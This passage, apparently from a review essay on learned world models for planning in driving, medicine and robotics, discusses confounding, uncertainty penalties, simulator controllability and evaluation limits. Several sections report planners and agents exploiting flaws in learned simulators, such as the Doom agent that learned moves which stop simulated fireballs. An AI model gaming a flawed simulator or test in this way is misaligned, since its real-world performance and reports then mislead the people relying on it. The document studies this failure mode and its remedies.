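In seven of thirteen combinations of simulator, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this problem with a different search method in a simulated maze. The first 10 adjustments to a plan reduced its real error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 adjustments the error was 23.4. Meanwhile, the gap between predicted and real error almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. In both papers, the "real" results come from a hand-built simulation that the learned simulator imitates, so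 none of them come from a physical robot.

### Exploiting a learned video game

The best-known case is the agent in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It plays a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a simulator on them, and trained the agent entirely inside it.

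In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent had access to the simulator's internal numbers, which made such tricks easier to find.

Their remedy was to make the simulator less predictable. It gives probabilities for the next frame, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it draws from them. At a higher temperature, a trick that exploits one flaw works less reliably. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

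| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two agents with almost perfect simulator scores had learned nothing useful. But at the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had no need to search for a flaw, and this result is not a clear example of exploitation.

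The remedy worked, but no one could have chosen the right temperature from the simulator's scores, which were highest at 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber found 1.15 by testing agents in the real game. For a car, the agent trained at 1.30 might even be a better choice than the one trained at 1.15. Its average score was lower, but its scores varied only a quarter as much.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy estimate and moving it towards the value expected beforehand, by more if the estimate is noisier. Suppose merges have an average value of about 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A familiar merge scores 60 with a typical error of 5, and an unusual one scores 70 with a typical error of 20. The standard correction multiplies each score's distance from 50 by 10²/(10² + error²). This gives 58 for the familiar merge and 54 for the unusual one, so the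 planner should choose the familiar one. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities, which for a learned simulator means knowing how large its error typically is for each plan.

Many methods estimate this with an *ensemble*, a group of simulators trained on the same data from different random starting points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, measures disagreement as the average squared distance between each simulator's prediction and the group's mean. If five simulators place the van at 19.9, 20, 20, 20 and 20.1 metres, the disagreement is 0.004. If they place it at 12, 15, 20, 24 and 29 metres, the mean is the same but the disagreement is 37.2, a sign that the planner should avoid that plan.

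*MOPO* (2020) turned such an estimate into a method for training policies from a fixed set of recordings:

1. Train the ensemble on the recordings.
2. Generate rollouts, and compute an uncertainty u for each step from the ensemble.
3. Replace the predicted reward r with r − λu, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Train the policy on these reduced rewards.

According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original method based u on the simulators' own estimates of the noise in their predictions, not on their disagreement, and later researchers substituted other measures. MOReL, also from 2020, is stricter. According to *UNIQ* (2026), simulated steps on which the ensemble disagrees too much lead into a "HALT" region with an enormous penalty, so the policy learns to avoid it.

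*MOPO* proves that its policy will do about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the simulator's real error. But as *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, nobody can calculate the real error without knowing the real system, so in practice u is a guess. Guessing too high also makes the policy worse. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the recordings contain it.

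Another approach keeps the planner close to recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4 does by penalising departures from imitated actions. *Back on Track* (2026) searches only around the actions that an existing policy would take, and reports that this reduces exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Tian and colleagues tried the simplest version, limiting every action to the range in the training data. On the Wall task, the share of problems that the planner solved and then lost fell from 52% to 37%. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it stayed at 16%. Nearly all the actions in that task were already within the recorded range, and the simulator's errors came from the order in which the planner combined them.

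Liu and colleagues had more success by learning from recordings which action sequences lead from one place to another. Their planner generated 100 such sequences and used the simulator only to choose among them. The planner's real error was 20.2, lower than at any stage of the original search. But the sequences have to suit the goal. When the simulator chose among recorded sequences that only began in a similar state, it ranked them more reliably, but the real error was 30.1.

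### When every simulator makes the same mistake

An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members differ. Each simulator's prediction is the true value plus a shared error b plus an individual error. The mean prediction also contains b, so b cancels out when we measure disagreement by subtracting the mean from each prediction. If the van is actually at 26 metres, the five simulators that agree on 20 still have a disagreement of 0.004, so the penalty is close to zero.

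The members of an ensemble are likely to share errors because they learn from the same data. If a sensor recorded every distance too short, or the logs contain no example of an action, every member learns from data with that flaw or gap. Adding members doesn't fix this. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) draws its ensembles from a pool of 100 simulators but trains all 100 on one dataset.

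Tian and colleagues traced the failures on the Wall task to a flaw of this kind. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the position labels recorded only one. The simulator learned both and predicted half the true change in position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Correcting the labels raised success from 39% to 82%. Penalising disagreement among five simulators, without correcting the labels, raised it to 61%, about half the gain. The penalty helped even here, probably because the oversized actions were often outside the recorded range, where the simulators also differed in other ways.

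Studies differ on how well disagreement tracks error in general. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that the two are typically highly correlated outside the training data, and *UNIQ* also treats disagreement as a reliable signal there. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested five versions of one simulator. Disagreement ranked the errors fairly well when the actions resembled those of a policy trained for the task (a correlation of 0.678), but barely at all when the actions were random (0.027). This is only one family of simulators, but the result is worrying for planners because an unrestricted search can easily leave the range of actions where disagreement tracks error.

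Penalties can still be useful in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) reports that an ensemble with an uncertainty penalty produced policies that worked on physical robots. Tian and colleagues propose a check that needs no ensemble. A small network estimates from the predicted states which actions would have produced them, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success on the Wall task from 39% to 76% with the labels still wrong. It didn't significantly help the six planners that rarely lost solved problems, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

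The most direct remedy is to correct the simulator errors that the planner exploited. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a simulator predicted that a cube would attach to a robot arm even when the grasp had missed. The researchers ran the planner in the original task, recorded its failures, retrained the simulator on them and then retrained the planner. On the harder problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that simulator and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They couldn't say when the planner would start exploiting errors again. The method has a worse drawback in driving and medicine, where the failures it needs to record could be crashes or overdoses.

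### Why a training simulator cannot certify its own planner

If training favours plans that the simulator overrates, a good score in the same simulator is weak evidence that the planner is safe. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training in a simulator favours behaviour that scores well there, whether it is good or the simulator overrates it.
2. The simulator overrates some unsafe behaviour that the planner could learn, and the developer doesn't know all of it.
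3. A test in the same simulator contains the same errors, so it overrates the same behaviour.
4. An unsafe planner that exploits these errors can therefore pass the test as easily as a safe one.
5. A pass is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe planner would probably have failed.

Passing a test in the training simulator doesn't by itself establish that a planner is safe. For example, of Ha and Schmidhuber's five agents, the one that scored highest in the simulator, with 2,086, scored lowest in the real game.

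The second premise is the easiest to dispute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some reversals are almost inevitable, but not that they involve anything dangerous. To claim safety, though, a developer has to show that they don't, and the simulator's own scores can't establish this. Simulated tests still have many uses even if the argument holds. A failure in the training simulator is informative because the planner failed despite having every chance to adapt to that simulator's errors. A pass can also be informative if other evidence shows that simulated scores match real ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* offers one simulator for both training and evaluation, but also compares its scores with scores on real robots.

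Testing the planner in a second simulator helps if that simulator has different errors. Suppose a second simulator that shares none of the first's errors would wrongly pass 1 in 100 unsafe planners that had exploited those errors. If it instead shared 10% of them, and always passed a planner that exploited a shared one, it would wrongly pass about 11 in 100. Passing the first simulator doesn't reduce this figure, because the planner learned to pass there. Two simulators trained on the same logs could share far more than 10% of their errors, which is one reason engineering standards address independence between tools.

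The second simulator can also become a less independent test as it is reused. If a developer trains ten planners, tests them all in it and releases the one with the best score, that choice is itself a search, and it favors planners whose scores are too high. For ten equally good planners with independent errors in their test scores, the winner's score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Revising a planner until it passes has a similar effect.

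Testing the simulator on recordings it never trained on is also necessary, but it does not measure accuracy on the kind of plans the planner chooses. The recordings show what drivers and clinicians did, while the planner chooses plans through a search that favours the simulator's errors. In a study by Liu and colleagues, the simulator's ranking of recorded action sequences had a correlation of 0.41 with the real results, and it picked the best of eight 27% of the time. For plans produced by a long search, the correlation was −0.03 and it picked the best 12% of the time, no better than chance. The plans from the search may also have been more alike and so harder to rank, but the simulator overrated them by 17.4 on average, compared with 1.9 for the recorded ones.

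Held-out recordings can also contain the same flaws as the training data. The simulator for the Wall task had a normal error on held-out data because the labels there were wrong too. On another task, Tian and colleagues cut the held-out error from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems that the planner later lost rose from 7% to 10%. The rise may be chance, but the fivefold improvement in accuracy clearly didn't make the planner less prone to exploiting the simulator's errors. A more useful test would run the planner's chosen plans and compare the results with the simulator's predictions, but this requires the real system.

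The strongest reply is that the planner may never reach the region where the simulator is wrong, and sometimes it doesn't. Six of Tian and colleagues' thirteen planners rarely lost a problem they had solved, and two of those six never did, one on 46 problems and the other on 50. But the researchers learned this by executing the plans outside the learned simulator. Fifty problems is also a small sample, because a planner that fails on 6% of problems would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 50.

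A developer can't tell from the simulator's predictions whether a planner has stayed out of the faulty region either. For all but one of the failed plans on the Wall task, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. None of the scores Tian and colleagues computed from the predictions reliably separated successful plans from failed ones. A developer could instead restrict the planner to manoeuvres that real drives have already tested in similar traffic, but would need to check the restriction again after any change to the simulator or the planner. Even a change in the amount of search could matter, since doubling it on the Wall task cut success from 39% to 28%.

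## Predicting what an action would cause

A simulator can match its records perfectly and still give a planner wrong predictions about what an action would cause. The records show what happened after people chose an action, and people often choose for reasons that also affect the outcome. Doctors give strong drugs to very sick patients, so deaths often follow strong drugs. The planner needs a prediction of what would happen if it chose the action regardless of the patient's condition. These errors can affect the most common actions in the data, so a planner can encounter them without searching for them.

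### What follows an action and what it causes

The chance of an outcome Y after an action a is written

P(Y | H, A = a)

The bar means "given", H is the recorded history and A is the action. Among the recorded cases with history H in which someone took action a, this is the share that ended in Y. It is an *observational* probability. The *interventional* probability is written

P(Y | H, do(A = a))

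This is the share of cases with history H that would end in Y if someone imposed action a on all of them. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of whom were severely ill and half mildly ill. Only severity affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patients' survival.

| | Got the drug | Died | No drug | Died |
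|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both severity groups. But if the records leave out severity, a simulator can learn only the combined death rates in the bottom row. It predicts 33% deaths with the drug and 18% without, so the planner withholds the drug.

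To find what the drug causes, apply each group's death rate to everyone in that group. If all 1,000 patients got the drug, 200 severe and 25 mild patients would die, or 22.5%. If nobody got it, 250 severe and 50 mild patients would die, or 30%. The observational and interventional figures for the drug differ only in how they weight the two groups:

P(death | drug) = 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.33

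P(death | do(drug)) = 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225

Severe patients make up half of the hospital's patients but 80% of those who got the drug. Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the action and the outcome, and the error it produces is called *confounding*. When confounding reverses the apparent effect, as it does here, this is called Simpson's paradox. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (2020) uses the paradox to argue for simulators that represent hidden causes.

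The doctors' own choices led to 255 deaths. If the planner withheld the drug from everyone, 300 patients would die, although the simulator predicts 180. A test on held-out records wouldn't reveal the error, because as long as the doctors keep choosing the same way, the death rate among treated patients will stay at 33%, as the simulator predicts. Checks for biological plausibility wouldn't reveal it either. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) recommends constraining medical simulators with known limits on blood pressure, drug behaviour and disease progression, but a 33% death rate doesn't break any of these limits.

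Some predictors don't take the action as an input. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), they average over the actions in the data, which limits their use for planning. In this hospital, such a predictor would give 25.5% whether or not the patient got the drug. Adding the action as an input changes the predictions to 33% and 18%, which is worse for planning because the difference favors the wrong choice.

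### Hidden causes in driving logs

Human drivers often merge only after a sign that the driver behind will let them in, such as a glance or a slight drop in speed, and the logs may not record that sign. Suppose half of drivers are willing to let a car in. Willing drivers yield to a merging car 98% of the time and unwilling ones 30%. If the recorded drivers merged in front of 90% of the willing and 10% of the unwilling, the driver behind yielded in 91% of recorded merges. A simulator trained on these logs would learn that rate, but if a planner can't read the sign and merges anyway, the driver behind will yield only 64% of the time.

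A simulator trained on driving logs can misjudge the effect of braking. Drivers brake hard when they notice a hazard, such as a child hidden from the camera between parked cars, so hard braking comes before many near misses in the logs. The simulator may learn to predict danger after hard braking, and a planner that uses its predictions may then avoid braking.

*Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) acknowledges that a real driver may brake because of the third car ahead, or change lanes to avoid congestion further on. Its method nevertheless attributes every change in a neighbour's behaviour to the self-driving car. The paper calls this a useful approximation, but it is risky in a merge, where the method would treat a van slowing for traffic ahead as yielding to the self-driving car.

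*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) addresses the planner's question, "If I take action X, what will agent B do?", by giving the predictor one car's future path as an extra input. This yields an observational probability, meaning how likely each of B's responses was in the logs when another car took that path. *INTERACT* (2026) reports that most predictors ignore the self-driving car's intended path, and it adapts one called SMART to use that path without retraining. But *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that conditioning on an action doesn't by itself identify how the world would respond to an action nobody chose.

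*CAR-DESPOT* (2023) measured the gap in a small grid world with a hidden common cause. The probability of arriving one square up was 19% when the agent was observed choosing to move up, but 72% when the move was imposed. A planner that relied on the observational figure would likely undervalue a move that usually works.

A simulator can also respond badly to an imposed action when no hidden cause is involved. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) first let traffic simulators move every vehicle in a scene, then forced one car to follow its recorded path. In one scene, when the simulator controlled both cars, the front car went through a yellow light. When the front car followed its recorded path, it stopped at the light, and the simulated car behind drove into it. This is probably because a simulator trained to move all vehicles together learns to make their actions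 fit together, and gets little training in responding to a car it doesn't control. A driving policy trained in this simulator would learn that stopping at a yellow light causes crashes.

In tests on 4,393 scenes, forcing the car onto its recorded path lowered a realism score by more than 0.05 in 16.7% of scenes for TrafficBots V1.5, 35.6% for GUMP and 0.6% for SMART. SMART learns to predict from recorded histories instead of its own rollouts, so it doesn't learn to depend on controlling every vehicle. Schofield and colleagues retrained TrafficBots with a random 10% of vehicles following their recorded tracks, which cut the share of affected scenes to 7.2%. Retraining could help here because the logs already included drivers' responses to a car that stops. The logs don't provide this information when the cause of a driver's action is missing from them.

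### Actions nobody took

*Action coverage* is the extent to which the records include each action in each kind of situation. It can be incomplete even if there are no hidden causes. Suppose the hospital does record severity, but its doctors gave the drug to every severe patient. No record then shows what happens to a severe patient without the drug. A neural network will still predict an outcome, perhaps by extrapolating from mild patients, but nothing in the data supports that prediction.

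*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) reduces the problem to two actions. People always take action 0, and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also lead to 0 in one possible world, but would lead to 1 in another. Both worlds produce identical records, so no method can determine from the records which world produced them.

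The longer a plan is, the fewer recorded patients will have received all of it. Suppose a clinician makes 12 dosing decisions over two days of sepsis treatment, each time with an even chance of choosing the dose the planner recommends. Only one patient in 4,096 would receive the whole plan, so 10,000 records would contain two or three such patients, even though each individual dose is common.

This matters for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a policy would do from records made under a different one. One approach runs the policy in a simulator trained on the records. Another reweights the records. In the original drug example, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones got the drug. Reweighting estimates what would happen if everyone got it by counting each treated severe patient as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients and each treated mild patient as 1/0.2 = 5. The 160 deaths among treated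 severe patients become 200, and the 5 among treated mild patients become 25, which gives the correct death rate of 22.5%.

Reweighting avoids the simulator's prediction errors but is vulnerable to the same two problems in the data. If severity isn't recorded, every treated patient counts as two and the estimate goes back to 33%. If doctors never gave the drug to mild patients, the weight for those patients would be 1/0, which is undefined. For the 12-step sepsis plan, each matching patient would count as 4,096, so the whole estimate could depend on whether one person survived.

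### Why more records of the same kind don't help

With 500 treated patients, the 95% margin of error around the 33% death rate is about 4 percentage points. With 500,000 from the same hospital, it would shrink to about 0.13 points, but the estimate would still be 33%, so the extra records would only make the wrong answer look more certain. An ensemble wouldn't correct the estimate either, because all its members would share the error.

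A larger dataset can improve coverage of actions that people take rarely. If one doctor in a thousand withholds the drug from severely ill patients, a million records will include useful examples. More records don't help if no doctor ever withholds the drug, because none of them will contain an example.

Yu proves that confounding can remain even if a learner knows the exact probability of everything in the records. In the proof, a person tosses a coin and takes action 1 if it lands heads and action 0 if it lands tails. The outcome always matches the action, either because the action causes the outcome or because the coin causes both. If someone imposed action 1, the outcome would be 1 every time in the first case and half the time in the second. Both cases produce identical records, so it is impossible to determine which is true by collecting more data or using a larger model.

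The same paper calculates how much reward this ignorance can forfeit. Suppose a familiar action always yields a reward of 0.5, while an untried one yields either always 1 or always 0. Any method that learns only from records of the familiar action risks falling at least 0.25 short of the best choice in one of the two cases. Trying the other action once removes that risk. Real treatments have variable outcomes, so a hospital would need many trials to learn as much.

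A system can sometimes collect the missing evidence by acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) shows that retraining a model on the real results of its own actions can remove confounding if those actions don't depend on the hidden information. The doctors gave the drug to half of all patients, so a system that copied this rate without knowing severity would in effect assign the drug at random. In its new records, 22.5% of patients would die with the drug and 30% without it.

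But a planner that takes the action with the best predicted outcome won't assign the drug at random. It would withhold the drug from everyone, and 30% would die instead of the predicted 18%. Retraining on these results wouldn't change its choice, because 30% is still below the 33% death rate in the old records for patients who got the drug, and the planner never collects new evidence about giving it.

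### When records can support causal predictions

According to Yu, the observational probability equals the interventional one under three conditions:

- *Consistency*: the recorded action must be the same action that the planner would take.
- *Exchangeability*: among cases with the same recorded history, those that received an action must not differ in their prospects from those that didn't. This holds if the history includes every common cause of the action and the outcome.
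- *Positivity*: every action the planner considers must have some chance of appearing in the records for that history.

In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible to predict an action's effects from logs for fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots, if the log holds everything the controller used. They consider it generally impossible for simulators trained on videos of people, where another model has to guess the actions. Driving and medicine fall between these cases.

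Exchangeability is doubtful in human driving logs, because drivers see and hear things that the equipment doesn't record. It can be much more plausible in logs from self-driving software. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that exchangeability holds if a controller chooses its actions using only information that the simulator also receives, plus independent randomness. A hidden influence on the outcome, such as the van driver's mood, then doesn't cause confounding, because the software couldn't have responded to it. Safety drivers can reintroduce confounding, though, if they take over because of something that only they noticed.

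The same paper warns that a controller without any randomness takes only one action in each situation, so its logs contain no data on the alternatives. The logs with the least confounding may therefore also have the least variety. A developer could deliberately vary the car's choice among acceptable actions, such as which of two safe gaps to take. That would give good evidence about ordinary merges but little about near-collisions, where nobody could responsibly choose the car's action at random.

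Hospital charts record the test results, vital signs and diagnoses that explain much of a doctor's choice of dose. But a doctor may also respond to a patient's colour or laboured breathing, or to a nurse's concern, without recording any of it. Doctors have different habits, so similar patients sometimes get different treatments, but the charts probably contain the fewest examples of alternative treatments where doctors agree most strongly on what to do.

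A randomised trial solves the confounding problem by assigning treatment at random, so severely ill patients are as likely to get the drug as not. It can do this only where doctors are unsure which treatment is better, and it usually compares just a few options. A trial could settle whether one drug works, but it couldn't test every plan a planner might find, because 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors at each of 12 decisions give about 60 million billion possible two-day sequences.

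The most practical approach is probably to combine plentiful records with data from imposed actions, which is harder to collect. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) develops a method for learning from both, and cautions that confounded records can mislead. How much a developer can rely on the records alone is partly a matter of judgement. As *Counterfactual World Models* notes, logs can reveal that an action is missing, but they can't confirm that no hidden cause affected people's choices. To judge whether one did, the developer has to know how the drivers or doctors made their decisions.

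### Bounds in place of a single answer

If the conditions fail, the records may still narrow down the possible causal effects. *Partial identification* means finding the range of effects that fit the data and any assumptions the analyst makes.

Take the hospital again, with severity unrecorded. Of the 500 patients who got the drug, 165 died. The records don't show what would have happened to the other 500 with the drug, so between none and all of them might have died. If everyone got the drug, deaths would therefore lie between 165 and 665 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, if nobody got it, they would lie between 90 and 590. Assumptions can narrow these ranges:

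| Assumption | Deaths if everyone got the drug | Deaths if nobody got it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% to 66.5% | 9% to 59% |
| Treated patients were at least as sick as untreated ones | 16.5% to 33% | 18% to 59% |
| The drug never causes a death | 16.5% to 25.5% | 25.5% to 59% |

In the second row, "at least as sick" means the treated group would have died at least as often as the untreated group if both had received the same treatment. Under this assumption, at most 33% of the untreated patients would have died with the drug, and at least 18% of the treated patients would have died without it. The confounded simulator therefore predicts the highest possible death rate with the drug and the lowest possible death rate without it.

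A cautious planner might choose the treatment with the lower worst-case death rate. With no assumptions, it would withhold the drug, because 59% is lower than 66.5%. If it assumed that doctors had treated the sicker patients, it would give the drug, because 33% is lower than 59%. The data are the same in both cases, so the choice depends entirely on the assumption, which the hospital's doctors can judge better than the simulator's developer can. In the third row, the assumption alone rules out the drug being worse than no drug.

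Bounds are least informative for long plans. If only one patient in 4,096 happened to receive the full 12-step sepsis plan, the range of survival rates consistent with the records alone, without further assumptions, would cover almost everything from 0% to 100%. A single survival rate from a simulator does not show this uncertainty.

Even a perfect trial may not show how many patients a drug saves and how many it kills. If 22.5% of patients die with the drug and 30% die without it, the drug could be saving 7.5 patients in 100 and killing none, or saving 30 and killing 22.5. Crash investigators face the same difficulty when they ask whether a car would have avoided a van by braking earlier. This question is an *individual counterfactual*, which asks what would have happened if a different action had been taken in the very same circumstances. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that records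 of what happened can't generally answer such questions.

The paper partially solves this by adding the simulator's predicted difference between the two actions to the actual outcome. If a boat drifted two metres further than predicted on one heading, the method assumes it would have done the same on another. In four simulated systems, the predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46% without this correction. The method works over short periods when the hidden influence adds its own push, as a current does. It can fail when the influence changes the strength of the action itself, as ice does to braking, or when objects may collide. Records can sometimes show that such an interaction is large, but never that it is small.

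## Driving: realistic scenes and wrong verdicts

In February 2026, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in major US cities, announced a generative simulator meant to help with what-if questions that often can't be answered from driving logs. The Waymo World Model can start from a recorded drive and generate what the car's cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would have registered if the car had done something else. For example, Waymo describes taking a drive in which its car gave way and checking whether it could safely have gone ahead. The answer depends on how other drivers would have reacted to a move the car never made.

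### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's model starts from Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data in the form that Waymo's sensors record. According to Waymo, most driving simulators learn only from a company's own drives, so they can't show much that didn't happen on those drives.

Engineers can control the simulation by specifying the car's driving inputs, by arranging the road layout, traffic signals and other road users, or by describing the weather, time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded at that spot. Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for scenes that take a long time to play out.

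Waymo says the model follows driving inputs and stays realistic even on new routes. Its evidence is a set of demonstrations, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also mentions billions of miles of virtual driving, but it doesn't say how many were in the new model.

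Videos can teach a model what a flooded street looks like, but they contain no lidar data. Still water can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor, so a real flooded street may return far fewer points than a dry one. Waymo would need lidar recordings of real floods to check whether its model reproduces this effect. Developers would have something to investigate if the planner drove into the simulated water, but even if it stopped, they wouldn't know whether it would recognise a real flood.

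Inferring a simulator error from a failure on the road is just as uncertain. Suppose a robotaxi drove into floodwater after months of simulated testing. The simulator might have misrepresented the water. But the developers might never have simulated a flood on that kind of road, or they might have found the problem and relied on a weather restriction that failed. To attribute the failure to the simulator, an investigator would have to recreate the event in it and show that the planner passes the simulated test.

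### Whether the simulated car obeys

Control over generated driving scenes has grown quickly. *VehDyn* (2026) traces it from GAIA-1, which predicted video from text and the car's actions, to GAIA-2, which also lets the user control other vehicles and the camera arrangement. Vista, a widely tested public model, learned from internet driving videos and accepts a path or a command. In a conventional simulator, an object sits at exactly the coordinates the engineer enters. *From Generation to Simulation* argues that video models trade some of that precision for generality. Of the 200 papers it surveys, 125 list control as a main contribution.

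Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of world models that a model can accept a command and still return a smooth, realistic video that doesn't follow it. They argue that a test has to compare the requested and actual movement in the same units, and check that unrelated parts of the scene stay the same.

*ACT-Bench* (Arai, Ishihara and colleagues, 2024) made the first half of that comparison for two simulators. It paired short clips from nuScenes with paths for nine manoeuvres, such as stopping or curving left, to make 2,286 test cases. Each simulator had to continue the clip for about four seconds along the requested path. A separate network then identified the manoeuvre in the generated video and estimated the path. On real clips, this network identified the manoeuvre correctly 94% of the time, and its path estimates were off by 0.8 metres on average.

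Vista carried out the requested manoeuvre in 30.7% of cases, and Terra, the researchers' own simulator, in 44.1%. The average distance between the requested path and the generated one was 4.5 metres for Vista and 4.0 for Terra. Both distances are more than the width of a lane, although much of the error may lie along the road instead of across it. Vista also tended to straighten curves, so if a planner swerved around a stopped lorry in a test, the simulator could show a collision that would not have happened on the road.

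The comparison favours Terra, because it accepted a new command for every frame while Vista accepted only one per round of generation. The network that judged the videos was also trained on real clips, so it may have misjudged some generated ones. Neither issue seems likely to explain why both simulators missed more than half of the commands. But these are 2024 models, and we can't assume the result holds for newer ones such as Waymo's. *HelloWorld* (2026) reports a similar problem in a newer system. When the model received only a rough control video, the car's path still deviated from the true one, and the researchers offer the car's exact positions as an additional input.

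### Objective mismatch

Vista's poor result on commands is hard to guess from its images. The usual measure of realism, the Fréchet Video Distance, compares the statistics of a set of generated videos with those of real ones, and lower is better. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025) lists a score of 89.4 for Vista on nuScenes, against 452 for an earlier system, DriveDreamer. The measure does not account for the command given to the car, so a convincing video of the wrong manoeuvre can score as well as one of the right manoeuvre.

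This is a case of *objective mismatch*, where the quantity a simulator learns to get right differs from the quantity that matters for the decision. Training usually reduces the average error over the whole scene, but a manoeuvre may depend on one small detail. In an image of 512 by 288 pixels, the brake lights of a van some way ahead might cover 50 pixels, or about one in 3,000. A simulator that draws the rest of the street perfectly but leaves the brake lights off has an almost perfect average score, but the planner keeps accelerating.

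In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) happened to measure how loosely a planner's mapping accuracy is connected to its driving performance. They trained the planner on real camera images, then tested it on real images, reconstructions of the same views, and reconstructions from positions away from the human driver's path. They scored how accurately it mapped the road and vehicles around it and how well it drove, each out of 100.

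| Images shown to the planner | Accuracy of its map | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Real, on the human's path | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Reconstructed, on the human's path | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Reconstructed, off the human's path | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Switching from real to reconstructed images lowered the planner's map accuracy by 8.4 points but hardly affected its driving. Moving off the path lowered its driving score by 17 points, with little change in map accuracy. Cao and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar positions, not flaws in the images, caused the drop in driving score. That is plausible, since planners that learn from human driving see few such positions. But the map score can't rule out image flaws. Since it can fall by 8 points with little effect on driving, a small flaw that does affect driving might barely change it.

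*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea by using video models for live planning. Each model predicted the results of several candidate plans, the planner carried out the best one, and the study measured how often the planner completed the task. The tasks used simulated rooms and a simulated robot arm. In one task, the planner had to identify an object that was partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. It succeeded in 50.3% of 551 trials without a video model and in 64.8% with the best commercial one, and the average number of steps fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

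Imagined futures therefore helped, but the models with the best-looking videos didn't reliably help most. How closely a model followed the actions mattered more. Further training on recordings of actions and their results also helped more than switching to a stronger video model. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised a simple rule-based planner's success rate from 39.0% to 60.6%, and a 14-billion-parameter model raised it to 63.0%. None of these tasks involves traffic, so the results don't show how well the models would predict another driver's response.

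*DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 video models on visual realism, plausible motion, consistency over time and control. General-purpose models produced better-looking videos but broke the laws of physics, while models made for driving produced more realistic motion but looked worse. A developer who chose a simulator by its looks could therefore get one whose vehicles move less realistically. *GenieDrive* (2025) suggests that such errors arise because models that turn commands directly into video can pick up biases from unbalanced driving data. Its model therefore first predicts which parts of the space around the car are occupied, then generates video that fits.

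### What the other drivers do

Arai and colleagues also noticed that commands to the simulated car sometimes affected other vehicles, a problem they call *causal misalignment*. When they commanded the car to slow down and stop behind another, the car in front stopped too. This probably happens because cars in driving logs usually stop when the car ahead has stopped, so the simulator has learned to generate both stops together.

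This could produce a wrong verdict in either direction. A planner that brakes for no reason would appear to have predicted a hazard, because the car ahead stops a moment later. A planner that brakes gently for a distant junction might fail, because its own braking makes the car ahead stop short.

Even without a command, a simulator has to produce events with the right probabilities. If the car ahead brakes hard in 2% of real situations of some kind but in only 0.5% of simulated ones, a planner that follows too closely will crash a quarter as often in the simulator as on the road. These probabilities are hard to check because each recorded situation happened only once, so nobody knows how likely its other possible outcomes were.

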